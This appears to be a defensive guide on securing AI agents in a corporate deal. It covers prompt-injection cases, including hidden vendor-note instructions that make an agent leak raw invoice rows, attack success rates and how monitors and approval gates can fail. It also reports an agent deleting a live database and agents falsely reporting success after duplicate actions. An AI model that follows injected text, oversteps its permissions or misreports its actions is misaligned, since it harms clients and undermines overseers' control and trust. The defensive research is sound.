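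A similar method works on a case close to the supplier contract. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the file. The tool, recipient and file name all pass inspection, so the breach can be detected only by tracing where the file's contents came from. The paper's software tracks which files went into each new one, and blocks a transfer if it would break the user's restriction or if the history is incomplete. For one agent, this cut the rate of unsafe actions from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent with little disruption to legitimate work. The software recognised 89.2 per cent of 120 violations and missed the rest.

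Labels protect information only if someone has labelled it correctly. Costa and colleagues treat the user's own messages as public by default, though a firm can change this. If the associate typed the 178 million ceiling into the request, the default label would let the agent send it to anyone. FIDES also does not stop indirect leaks through the agent's pattern of actions, such as what a seller can learn from the data-room log.

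Firms may also struggle to buy this protection. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that none offered trust labels. Of these, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 15 could ask for approval during a run. A firm that wants labels will probably have to build them into its own harness and decide what to show a reviewer when a message fails the check.

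### Screening documents for hidden instructions

A classifier here is a model that checks each document for injected instructions before the main model receives it. In the supplier case, it could remove the passage at step 1. A firm should add the classifier last because it only makes an attack less likely to work, even though it runs before the other defences. Microsoft combines a screening product called Prompt Shields with "spotlighting", which marks off untrusted text for the model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

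Screening tends to look better in tests than it is, because many tests use a fixed set of attacks. Ma and colleagues let the attack adapt to the defence. PIGuard, a classifier built for screening, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28 per cent of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Five of the defences they tested had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that agent, but only Progent also held against the adaptive ones. It restricts the agent's tool calls and does not try to recognise hostile text.

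*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which the success rate of attacks on defences inside the model's input rose from almost zero to more than 90 per cent once the attacker adapted. In the paper's own small test, 4.2 per cent of fixed attacks and 2.6 per cent of adaptive ones succeeded against Progent, a defence that works outside the model. The earlier work assumed a much stronger attacker, so the gap between the two kinds of defence is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

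False alarms are the main drawback of screening, and contracts are likely to cause many of them because clauses such as "the supplier shall deliver" are also instructions. A firm should measure how often the classifier blocks legitimate documents from its own past deals. Screening is still worthwhile because it catches crude attempts to hide instructions with little effort and alerts the deal team to possible tampering with the data room.

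### How often attacks succeed against current models

Models have become harder to fool with hidden instructions. In a general prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's own browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios.

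The browser result applies to Anthropic's own software, including its safeguards. VentureBeat reports that before the safeguards engaged, attacks hijacked the browser agent running Opus 4.8 in 31 per cent of attempts. A firm that runs the same model in its own harness may not have those safeguards, so it should not assume that it will get the published rate.

The number of attempts also matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for that older model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, ten attempts 33.6 per cent and a hundred attempts 63 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99 per cent of the time, so the model seems to have resisted some attacks consistently. Even so, anyone who can add many documents to a data room gets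 many attempts, so the single-attempt rate understates the risk.

Vendors' prompt injection results are hard to compare. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for four kinds of agent use, including rates for repeated attempts on some. OpenAI published a single score against known attacks on connectors, Meta used AgentDojo, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. An attack success rate of 2 per cent is low enough to let an agent read a data room unattended, but too high to let it also send email when one successful attack could reveal the price ceiling.

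### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly through one of its own AI tools. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean group and that North Korea denied it.

The attack on Binance began in June, when an engineer on its wallet team clicked a malicious advertisement while installing an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered program. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September they offered another engineer a fake job interview with a coding exercise that contained malware. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two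 wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. Binance and other platforms later froze about $2.85 billion.

Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees who were "vibe coding", or having AI write their software. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gives a more convincing account in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal argues that the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission were all familiar methods, and that "none of it required a model". The new element was that the attackers could use the victim's own AI. Segal thinks security experts have mostly asked what hackers can do with their own models and paid little attention to the tools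 that companies run internally.

Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", and Constantin's account does not mention prompt injection. The attackers controlled an employee's computer, so they may have given the tool orders as that employee. Several defences against hidden text would not prevent this, because they treat the user's request as trusted. On the invented deal, someone controlling the associate's laptop could ask the agent directly for the price ceiling, and the trust label would mark the request as genuine. The harness could block the agent from sending the figure outside the deal team, but the intruder could still read it on the associate's screen.

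## Sorting the agent's actions by what could go wrong

Access rights limit what the agent can reach, and the defences against hidden text limit where information can go. The firm still has to decide which of the remaining actions need a person's approval before the agent takes them. Requiring approval for every action would overwhelm the deal team, and people check less carefully as requests pile up. A firm can instead sort the actions into tiers, each with a single approval rule.

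### Listing and scoring the actions

The list starts from the tools, because the agent can act only through them. One tool often allows several actions. A tool that saves files might write to the deal team's folder or to a folder the firm shares with the buyer, and the agent can use a calendar tool to send an outsider a message in the text of an invitation. Some tools, such as a web browser or a tool that runs any program the model writes, allow more actions than anyone can list. The firm should leave those tools out or run them with no internet connection and no stored credentials.

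The firm then asks five things about each action: whether anyone can undo it, whether anything leaves the firm, whether it binds anyone, whose information it carries, and how much money a mistake could cost. Reversibility deserves the most weight. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, ranks it first among its criteria because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on what the tool does and how much work it takes to repair the result, not on who authorised the action. For example, a partner's approval makes a wrong email less likely, but it doesn't make the email any easier to recall once sent.

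Suppose the firm in the invented deal now gives its agent tools for sending email and uploading bids, and the harness holds each use until someone approves it. The scores might look like this, with invented sums:

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Leaves the firm? | Binds anyone? | Whose information? | Sum at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search cleared precedents | Nothing to undo | No | No | The firm's | Negligible |
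| Open a data-room document | No, the seller's log keeps the entry | Only the log entry | No | The seller's | Small |
| Edit the working copy of the valuation | Yes, from an earlier version | No | No | The buyer's | 100 euros |
| Email the seller's lawyers | No | Yes | Rarely | The buyer's | 50,000 euros |
| Accept a website's terms of use | Rarely | Yes | Yes, the firm | The firm's | Unknown |
| Submit the offer letter | No | Yes | Yes, the buyer | The buyer's | 5 million euros |

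The worst answer should normally set the tier, because in an average a small sum could offset a binding commitment. Terms of use are easy to overlook. A data room may require visitors to accept its terms before they can open any documents, so an agent that clicks "I agree" while trying to read a file may commit the firm to rules on copying or AI. A person should accept the terms before the agent starts.

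Opening a data-room document creates a log entry that the seller can see and nobody can erase, but an agent that needed approval for every document would be useless. The team can make the log less revealing by having the agent open every document in a folder, so the seller cannot tell which one mattered.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a longer scale for banks, with twelve classes of action. Drafts for a person are fully reversible, messages to outsiders are hard to reverse, and regulatory filings are "irreversible, with legal effect". Changing access permissions and creating or empowering other agents are the last two classes because both widen what the agent can do next. Each agent's profile lists its prohibited actions as well as its permitted ones. On the invented deal, the firm should prohibit the agent from changing permissions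 and let it use only subagents that the firm has set up in advance.

A sixth question, from *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, is whether an adversary can shape the action's inputs. An email the agent writes in response to a document in the data room deserves more suspicion than one based only on the associate's request.

### Four tiers for the deal

| Tier | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads | Searching precedents, opening data-room documents | Run and log |
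| 2. Internal edits | Updating the working valuation, saving drafts | Run and log; a person checks a sample afterwards |
| 3. Messages to outsiders | Questions to the seller's lawyers, notes to the buyer, invitations to outside guests | One person approves before sending |
| 4. Binding actions | Submitting an offer, signing, accepting terms | Two people approve, neither of whom instructed the agent |

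*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simpler scheme with three tiers. Low-risk actions run automatically, medium-risk ones trigger a notification, and high-risk ones wait for approval. That scheme would require the same approval for an ordinary email and a signed offer, although a mistake in the offer could cost a hundred times as much.

The guide also suggests that software could learn the thresholds from users, for example by no longer asking about web searches if the user always approves them. This is reasonable for searches, but an associate who approved every email without reading it would end up switching off the check. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem with "always allow" buttons, which widen an agent's permissions and offer no principled way to narrow them again. They cite the coding service Replit, whose agent deleted a live database in July 2025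 because its settings gave it write access during development work. Only the person responsible for the tier table should be able to move an action to a lighter rule.

### When review pays

Review before an action is worth its cost if:

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, d is the share of errors a reviewer catches, and c is the cost of the review. Without review, the expected cost is pL. With review, the firm pays c and still bears the loss from errors the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. Review is cheaper when c + p(1 − d)L < pL, which simplifies to the test above.

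*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for checking data that software has extracted from financial documents. It concludes that a single confidence threshold is not generally best for every field, because the consequences of errors and the cost of checks vary.

For the invented deal, assume that a reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors:

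| Action | Chance of error | Loss | Average loss prevented | Cost of review | Review first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal draft | 3% | 100 euros | 1.80 euros | 15 euros | No |
| Outside email | 1% | 50,000 euros | 300 euros | 15 euros | Yes |
| Offer letter | 0.5% | 5 million euros | 15,000 euros | 500 euros | Yes |

The internal draft is the least worth reviewing, although it is the most likely to be wrong. A full review would be worthwhile only if the draft's error rate exceeded 25 per cent.

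We can use the same calculation to decide whether to add a second approver. After the first review, 40 per cent of the errors remain. A colleague who reads the same text will probably miss some of the same errors, so suppose the second approver catches only a tenth of those left. On the email, that prevents an average loss of 20 euros for another 15 euros of work, and any delay would wipe out the 5-euro gain. On the offer letter, it prevents an average loss of 1,000 euros for another 500 euros of work.

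The burden of review goes beyond the reviewer's pay. *Queue & AI* (2026) treats the reviewer's time as scarce and also counts the delay each review causes to other work in the queue. On the night before a bid is due, taking ten minutes of a partner's time may be a far greater burden than usual.

If reviewing internal drafts doesn't pay, it may seem odd to check even a sample. One reason is that the firm needs the sample to estimate p. Another is that errors spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with a, the share of actions that nobody reviews, h, the expected harm from one unreviewed action on its own, and β, the rate at which errors spread through other unreviewed work. The average cost per action is:

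(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

When h is less than c, costs are lowest if the share of actions left unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), up to a maximum of 1. In the paper's example, where the harm is a third of the cost of review, that share is 78 per cent. For the internal drafts above, h is 3 euros and c is 15, so the share is 2/β. Some review is therefore worth its cost only if β is greater than 2, meaning that an error in a wholly unreviewed run does more than three times the harm of an isolated one. That is plausible for a valuation cell that feeds every later document. The model assumes a perfect reviewer, so it somewhat overstates the value of review.

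### Where the formula fails

Expected loss is a poor guide when a loss is rare but ruinous. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing 200 million euros has an expected loss of 2,000 euros. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors would save 1,200 euros on average, so by the formula, a review costing 1,500 euros would not be worthwhile. But a firm that the loss would bankrupt would have no later deals to make up for it. It should require approval whenever the possible loss exceeds a set amount.

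A firm also rarely knows p. If an agent completes n independent trials without an error, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than 0.5 per cent of offer letters are wrong would take about 600 letters without a mistake, more than most deal teams will ever send. The model's own confidence is a weak substitute. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that confidence may be well calibrated for each small piece of text but not for the whole document. Ordinary tests can also understate the danger from hidden instructions, because an attacker looks for the cases where the agent fails.

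But a rough estimate is often good enough. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which uses the standard version of this cost-loss model, shows that a wrong estimate adds cost only when it changes the decision. Reviewing the outside email is worth the cost even if the true error rate is one in 2,000 rather than the assumed one in 100. Reviewing the offer letter is still worth the cost at about one error in 6,000.

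An automated reviewer may depend more heavily on the error rate it is given. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude models checked AI-written drafts and were told to count a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. On those figures, a full check saves time on average when the error rate is above 4.5 per cent. In almost every review, the models checked either everything or nothing, and they switched from one to the other near that rate. A firm that gave such a reviewer too low an error rate would probably get very little checking.

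Review can also introduce mistakes. If an approver turns correct letters into wrong ones at a rate e, the average benefit falls to (pd − e)L. For the offer letter, pd is 0.3 per cent, so an approver who spoiled more than 3 letters in 1,000 would do more harm than good. After any last-minute change to the price, somebody should check the letter again.

Finally, some duties require approval whatever the formula's result. California's bar expects human review before a lawyer's agent sends client information outside the firm, even if the email looks harmless and the formula gives a saving of only a few cents. A client's engagement terms may require the same. The firm should enter these duties in the tier table as fixed minimums and use the formula only to decide whether to add more review.

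### Checking each action against a contract

A tier table has no effect until the harness enforces it. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, describe one way to do this, the typed action contract, which is a software specification, not a legal agreement. Each contract specifies one action's inputs, the checks they must pass, who may use the action and the code that carries it out. "Typed" means each input must be of a fixed kind, such as a number, a date or a name from a list. The model proposes the action and fills in the inputs, and the firm's own software checks the permissions and inputs before running the code.

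The contract for submitting an offer could require:

- a price in euros no higher than the board has authorised for this bid;
- a recipient named in the seller's instructions;
- a label of "binding" or "non-binding";
- the exact version of the letter;
- two approvals of that version.

The board has so far authorised a bid of 171 million euros, and its ceiling of 178 million is the most the buyer would pay if the bidding rose. In the earlier example, the agent's letter offered 180 million. The price check would have blocked that letter even if both approvers had missed the mistake.

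In Sohail and Haider's system, the software first hides from the model any action the user is not allowed to take. When the model proposes an action, the software checks the user's permission again, looks for missing inputs and applies the same rules that govern a human user's entries. It holds sensitive actions for confirmation. If a name matches several records, it returns the candidates and waits for the user to choose.

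The system was tested in a customer-management application on 25 tasks, most of them designed to provoke failures. With every layer on, it completed 23 tasks and carried out no unsafe action. With the permission filter, input checks and confirmation step off, it completed 17 and carried out two unsafe actions. In one, the model added a note to the wrong client's record, and in the other it entered incorrect data for a client it had misidentified. The application's own access controls did not block either action, because the user had permission and the inputs were valid. On a deal, an agent making the same mistake might send a draft to the wrong lawyer when two approved recipients are named Schmidt.

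The checks slowed routine actions from about 4.5 to 6 seconds, and a person had to step in on 8 of the 25 tasks. The checks probably raised the completion rate because the model could correct itself when it got a specific error message, such as a list of missing fields, but had to guess what was wrong when it got a general failure message.

This is a small test. Sohail and Haider ran each task once per set-up, in one application, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. They also switched off all three layers together, so the results cannot show how much each one contributed. The permission filter is the most dependable part because it works the same way whatever the model produces. The check for ambiguous names caught only three out of four cases.

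Singapore's central bank has proposed similar checks for finance in its July 2026 framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. Before an agent acts, the framework checks the proposed action against the agent's identity, its delegated authority, the institution's controls and set risk thresholds. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

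### Small actions that add up

Suppose the agent may order company reports for up to 200 euros each without approval. It could order 300 in one night and spend 60,000 euros without breaking that limit. Hsu and colleagues therefore list caps on value, volume and velocity, which limit how much the agent spends, how many transactions it makes and how fast it makes them. A cap of 1,000 euros for the whole deal would stop the agent after five reports at 200 euros each. The caps must cover all the agents on the deal together, since subagents with separate allowances could jointly exceed the total.

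Messages that are harmless on their own can also leak a secret when combined. On Monday, the agent tells the seller's lawyers that a bank has committed a loan of 89 million euros to the buyer. On Thursday, it tells them that the loan will cover at least half of the price. An approver could reasonably accept either email alone, but together they reveal that the buyer cannot pay more than 178 million euros, the board's secret ceiling.

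Hossain and colleagues call this kind of breach a cumulative violation, because it shows only when someone reads an action together with earlier steps. Their monitor, which traces where each file's contents came from, detected 69 of 80 such violations. It detected 48 when it kept its running record of earlier events but not the links between files, and 16 without that record. A tier check applied to one action at a time will therefore miss most cumulative violations.

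Tracing files would not fully solve the loan problem, because the seller can calculate the ceiling by combining figures from two emails. The monitor could establish that both emails drew on the buyer's financing papers, but not that together they reveal the ceiling. A blunt rule works better here. Someone who knows what the seller has already heard must approve anything that draws on those papers.

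The monitor returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete. Blocking every unknown action is safe but also stops legitimate work. With this rule, agents completed only 76.7 per cent of legitimate tasks when Hossain and colleagues removed some of the records. They suggest sending unknown cases to a person along with a statement of what is missing. On the deal, an internal edit with an incomplete history would then need one approver, just as a message to an outsider does.

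### Separating instruction from approval

Under division of duties, an old control in banking, the employee who requests a payment cannot also release it. For agents, this means that nobody may both instruct the agent and approve its binding action. Suppose the associate misremembers the authorised bid as 180 million euros and gives the agent that figure. The associate would probably approve the resulting letter, because it contains the figure they expect. The rule also protects against a stolen login, since an intruder on the associate's laptop could instruct the agent but not approve the offer.

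Hsu and colleagues include dual control "enforced at the tool" in their catalogue of controls, though they do not test it. On the deal, this means the upload tool itself blocks any bid without two valid approvals. The harness records who started the run and who changed its instructions, and rejects those people as approvers. It must also prevent the agent from using the approval button. If the agent works in the associate's browser, approvals need a separate login on another device.

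Software cannot detect every conflict. If a partner tells the associate what to ask for, the partner has also instructed the agent, but the log names only the associate. The firm needs a written rule for such cases, and named deputies so that nobody waives the rule to meet a deadline. One of the two approvers could be the buyer's director who is authorised to sign offers. That director's approval would also confirm that the firm has the client's authority.

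The rule for messages to outsiders can be looser. The associate who asked for an email may approve it, just as people read their own emails before sending them.

### How often people build in an approval step

Public examples suggest that approval steps are uncommon. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 templates that use language models on n8n, a platform where people build automations by connecting blocks on a screen. The study traced the steps after each language model to see whether its output could reach an outside action, such as an email or a database entry, and whether a person had to approve it first.

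| Path from the model to an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through software checks or branching | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Direct, or with no detected check | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| Through a person | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| Could not be traced | 372 | 6.20% |

About 3.9 per cent of templates with a path to an outside action included a human step. That share may overstate the oversight, because a template counted if just one path went through a person, even if another path sent messages unchecked. But the search looked for explicit signs such as "wait for approval", so it could have missed human steps with vaguer names.

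The low figure does not mean that the other templates are unsafe. Outside actions in the study include writing to a database or online storage, which a firm might sensibly allow without approval. Many public templates are tutorials or demonstrations, and a company that adopts one can add its own approval step. Tang and colleagues studied designs rather than running systems, so they could not measure how often anything went wrong. They also did not study banks or law firms as a group.

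The study shows that a firm cannot count on a ready-made template to include an approval step, although the survey of production systems by Wang and colleagues showed that the feature is widely available. One n8n invoice template uses it selectively. Software checks the model's output for duplicates and compares it with existing records, and only ambiguous invoices go to a person, who marks them as paid or unpaid or archives them.

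## Designing the approval step

An approval gate in the harness stops an action until an authorised person accepts it. The gate is useful only if that person's decision controls what happens next. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, replayed the approval steps of 59 public workflows from the automation platform n8n and chose "reject" in each. Four workflows carried out the action anyway. Three never checked which answer the person had given, and the fourth recorded the rejected item as approved. An inspection that checked only whether an approval step existed would have missed all four failures.

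### One approval, from proposal to execution

On the invented deal, the buyer's board has authorised a bid of 171 million euros. The agent has drafted the offer letter and issued a tool call to upload it to the seller's data room. A sound approval would run like this:

1. The harness holds the call and saves a copy of everything in it: the letter, its attachments, the recipient and the label "non-binding". The agent cannot change this copy.
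2. The harness sends the request to two people who may approve offers, neither of whom instructed the agent.
3. The upload stays blocked while they decide. The harness saves the state of the run, so the request survives a restart.
4. Each approver reads the saved letter and the evidence behind it, and accepts. The harness records who decided, when, on which version, and what the screen showed.
5. Just before the upload, the harness checks that the letter and recipient are the same, that the board's authority still stands, and that the approvals are still valid and unused.
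6. It uploads the letter once, under a reference that lets the data room recognise a repeat.
7. It stores the data room's receipt beside the approvals in the audit log.

In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) describe a business system that handles suspended tool calls in much this way. When a call needs approval, the system saves the call's inputs and risk assessment as a snapshot, notifies the approver and suspends the call. After approval, the call resumes from the snapshot, so the model cannot regenerate the inputs with different values. Twenty of the system's 85 tools require approval. Pan and Hou compared their whole design with a conventional one on 50 tasks, but did not test the approval step separately.

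Ordinary code should decide when an agent must ask for approval and whom it must ask. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) illustrates approval with a log from an email agent, in which a language model judges when to ask for approval and the person who started the run gives it. If an offer letter were handled this way, a mistaken model could skip the approval, or a person who gave the agent the wrong price could approve the letter themselves.

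### Binding the approval to the exact action

The harness can detect changes with a hash, a short code that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different code, and nobody can practically construct a second file with the same one. If H is the hash function, the harness could compute

h = H(action, recipient, label, H(letter), H(attachments))

and store h with each approval. Suppose both approvers accept the letter at two o'clock, and ten minutes later the agent replaces it with the previous day's draft, which offers 180 million euros. The harness computes h again before uploading, gets a different code and refuses. The same check catches a changed recipient or attachment. An approval that recorded only the file name would still have looked valid.

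European payment law has a similar rule. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of an EU regulation, requires the code that authorises an online payment to be specific to the amount and the payee. Changing either invalidates the code. The rule is a good model for offer letters, though it does not cover them.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, make the approval a condition that software checks at the moment of action. Each approval is an entry in a ledger, a record that software can add to but not rewrite. A separate program, the commit adapter, holds the only credential for the outside action, and it acts only if four conditions hold:

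- The steps that the run actually took passed through the required approval.
- The approver decided under the policy version and the ledger state that the system fixed when the transaction began.
- The file about to go out has the same hash as the approved file.
- Any reused or automatic decision meets the policy's conditions for reuse or automation.

The approval step needs a credential separate from the agent's. In older software, the person who approved a change usually held the login that carried it out, so the change couldn't happen without them. An agent with its own login can act before the approver has decided. On the deal, the adapter should hold the upload key, and neither the agent nor any program it runs should have access to it.

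An agent may also act on an approval that was given for an earlier action. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the adapter use a decision only once per transaction. A later transaction can reuse the decision if the policy and the relevant facts match exactly and the approver's authority is still valid. Each reuse creates a new record that links to the original decision. In a test on past human decisions, reuse would have avoided 0.9 per cent of code reviews, 16.8 per cent of translation reviews and 72.0 per cent of decisions on writing suggestions. However, about 38 per cent of the reused decisions on writing suggestions differed from what the person had decided. A firm should never reuse approval of an offer, because the rival bids and the board's view can change even if the letter stays the same.

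The evidence for the design is still limited. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded cases and checked 999 artificial plans, but did not run the design against a working approval system. The design also assumes one decision-maker per gate, so a firm would have to extend it for offers that need two.

A matching hash shows that the letter is unchanged, but not that it is still right. Deng and colleagues tested a bank transfer that a person had approved on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve. In all four approved cases, the agent framework Agno made the transfer anyway. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents, avoids this by treating approval as new information and evaluating the action again under the current rules before running it. If the seller posts corrected accounts after the approval, the harness should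 detect that a source of the price has changed and request approval again.

The agent's summary can also mislead the approver, for example by describing the upload as "the updated offer" when the letter has changed from non-binding to binding. The approver could then send a binding offer without realizing it, even though the hash matched. The screen should display the saved file itself, with the recipient taken from the tool call. A word-processor file can also contain comments and tracked changes that the screen does not show, so the harness should convert the letter to its final format before saving it.

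### Acting once, and only once

Networks sometimes lose messages, so if the upload times out, the harness cannot detect whether the data room received the letter. Sending it again may submit a second offer, and giving up may mean missing the deadline.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied whether models repeat an action when they receive no confirmation, using 25,930 runs on simulated services. The strongest models checked whether the action had gone through before trying again. They repeated it in 0.5 per cent of runs when it had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, but in 56 per cent when the first request was still on its way and the check found nothing.

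Li proves that checking alone cannot ensure an action happens exactly once unless there is a known limit on the delay. If the first request never arrived, the agent must send it again to finish the task. But a late request looks the same to the agent as a lost one, so the agent resends it and the action happens twice.

The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique reference that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiving system acts on it only once. Offering keys for every action cut Li's duplicate rate from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second, so the harness should attach the key itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the approval record. Deriving it from the inputs, as Pan and Hou do, could also block a second, intended action with the same inputs.

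Many email systems and data rooms do not accept such keys. With those systems, the harness should stop when it is unclear whether a send succeeded and ask a person to check with the seller's bank. The harness should not rely on the agent's report, because agents in Li's tests reported success in 90 per cent of the runs that contained a duplicate.

Approved actions can also fail to happen. Deng and colleagues found that one framework, CrewAI, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It had saved the decision but no longer listed the step as work to do. When that list was repaired, all 672 actions went through. In a test of Google's agent toolkit, a person approved two cancellations in one reply, and only one went through. On the deal, the log could show that an offer was approved even though it never reached the seller. The harness should raise an alarm if no receipt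 follows an approval within a few minutes.

### Cumulative violations

An approval can pass all these checks and still let through something the client has forbidden. In the invoice case from Hossain and colleagues, the user allowed the auditor "summary totals only", but the file awaiting approval contained raw invoice rows.

Binding the approval to the action does not help with a cumulative violation like this one, because the approver would still approve the wrong file. The approver needs to know how the agent made the file.

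Hossain and colleagues tested how best to show this with 80 volunteers, assigning 20 to each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, six on legitimate requests and six on violations, for a total of 960. The requests covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Some violations were cumulative, and others were visible in the action itself.

| Screen | What it showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
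|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the tool's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | Also the user's restriction and every earlier event, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, with the relevant events linked to a statement of the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

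For the invoices, the consequence screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. It did not label this a violation, so the person had to compare the effect with the restriction, which appeared at the top in the user's own words.

About three-quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts is less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95 per cent interval from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The gain in comprehension is also uncertain, but the time saved, about 5 seconds per decision, is somewhat clearer.

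The consequence screen did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such violations with each, perhaps because a single sentence cannot explain a file that passed through several others.

The fall in legitimate approvals also matters, because violations are probably much rarer on real deals than in the study. Suppose 1 request in 100 is a violation and the measured rates still hold. Over 10,000 requests, replacing the conventional prompt with the consequence screen would stop about 31 more violations but refuse about 580 more legitimate requests. Those extra refusals are reasonable for offers, where a refusal usually means someone reviews the offer again, but they are a heavy burden for routine emails.

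The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, not bankers or lawyers, and they reviewed a fixed set of invented cases. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The study gives good reason to show approvers the history of an action, but the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for a deal team.

It also assumed that every statement on the screen was correct. In its own test, the monitor that supplies these statements recognised 107 of 120 violations (89.2 per cent), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. When it misses a violation, the approver sees a reassuring screen. Among 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. These were scripted cases with mostly complete records, so a firm with gaps in its logs should expect worse results.

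### The approval screen for the offer letter

The consequence screen was designed to repeat the user's restriction word for word, show the exact action, combine the action and its history in one statement, and let the reviewer check every claim. These principles suit the offer letter well.

Suppose the seller already knows the size of the bank loan from Monday's email, as in the earlier example, and the draft offer now adds that the loan will cover at least half of the price. The screen might show:

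| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Client's instruction | "Submit a non-binding offer of 171 million euros by 5 pm on Friday. The seller must not learn how much higher we could go." (Buyer's director, Wednesday) |
| Action | Upload the letter to the seller's bid folder. The seller's bank and lawyers can open it. |
| Exact text | The full letter, as the seller will receive it, with no hidden comments or attachments |
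| Sources of the figures | 171 million euros: the board's resolution. Earnings of 19 million: the seller's latest accounts. Working-capital target of 30 million: the seller's draft agreement. |
| Changes since the last version | Price cut from 180 to 171 million euros. New sentence on the bank loan. |
| Effect | The new sentence draws on the buyer's financing papers. Monday's email already gave the seller the size of the loan. |
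| Unknown | Whether anyone has discussed the financing with the seller by phone |
| Decision | Approve this version, edit it, or reject it with a reason |

With the two facts about the loan side by side, an approver can see that together they reveal the board's price ceiling.

The agent may suggest the source of each figure, but ordinary software should confirm that the figure appears there and mark any that it cannot find. A person still has to judge whether it is the right figure. The screen must show each approver only the documents they are allowed to see. For example, if the agent took a clause from another client's agreement, the buyer's director should not see that agreement.

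Products vary widely in how much they show. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus gave almost no context when they asked for permission, while Claude Code and the coding agent Devin could show the exact changes to a file. The deal team should look for a product that can show the exact changes to a letter.

### Approve, edit or reject

A yes-or-no prompt is awkward when a letter is nearly right. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve a tool call, edit its inputs, reject it with feedback or answer a question from the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a person can confirm an action or take back control to change its details or add context.

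If a partner deletes the sentence about the loan, the new version has a new hash, and a director who approved the old version must approve again. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the hashes of the original, the change and the result, which lets an examiner see who altered what. An approver who changes the price, the recipient or the terms has in effect instructed the agent, so somebody else should approve the result.

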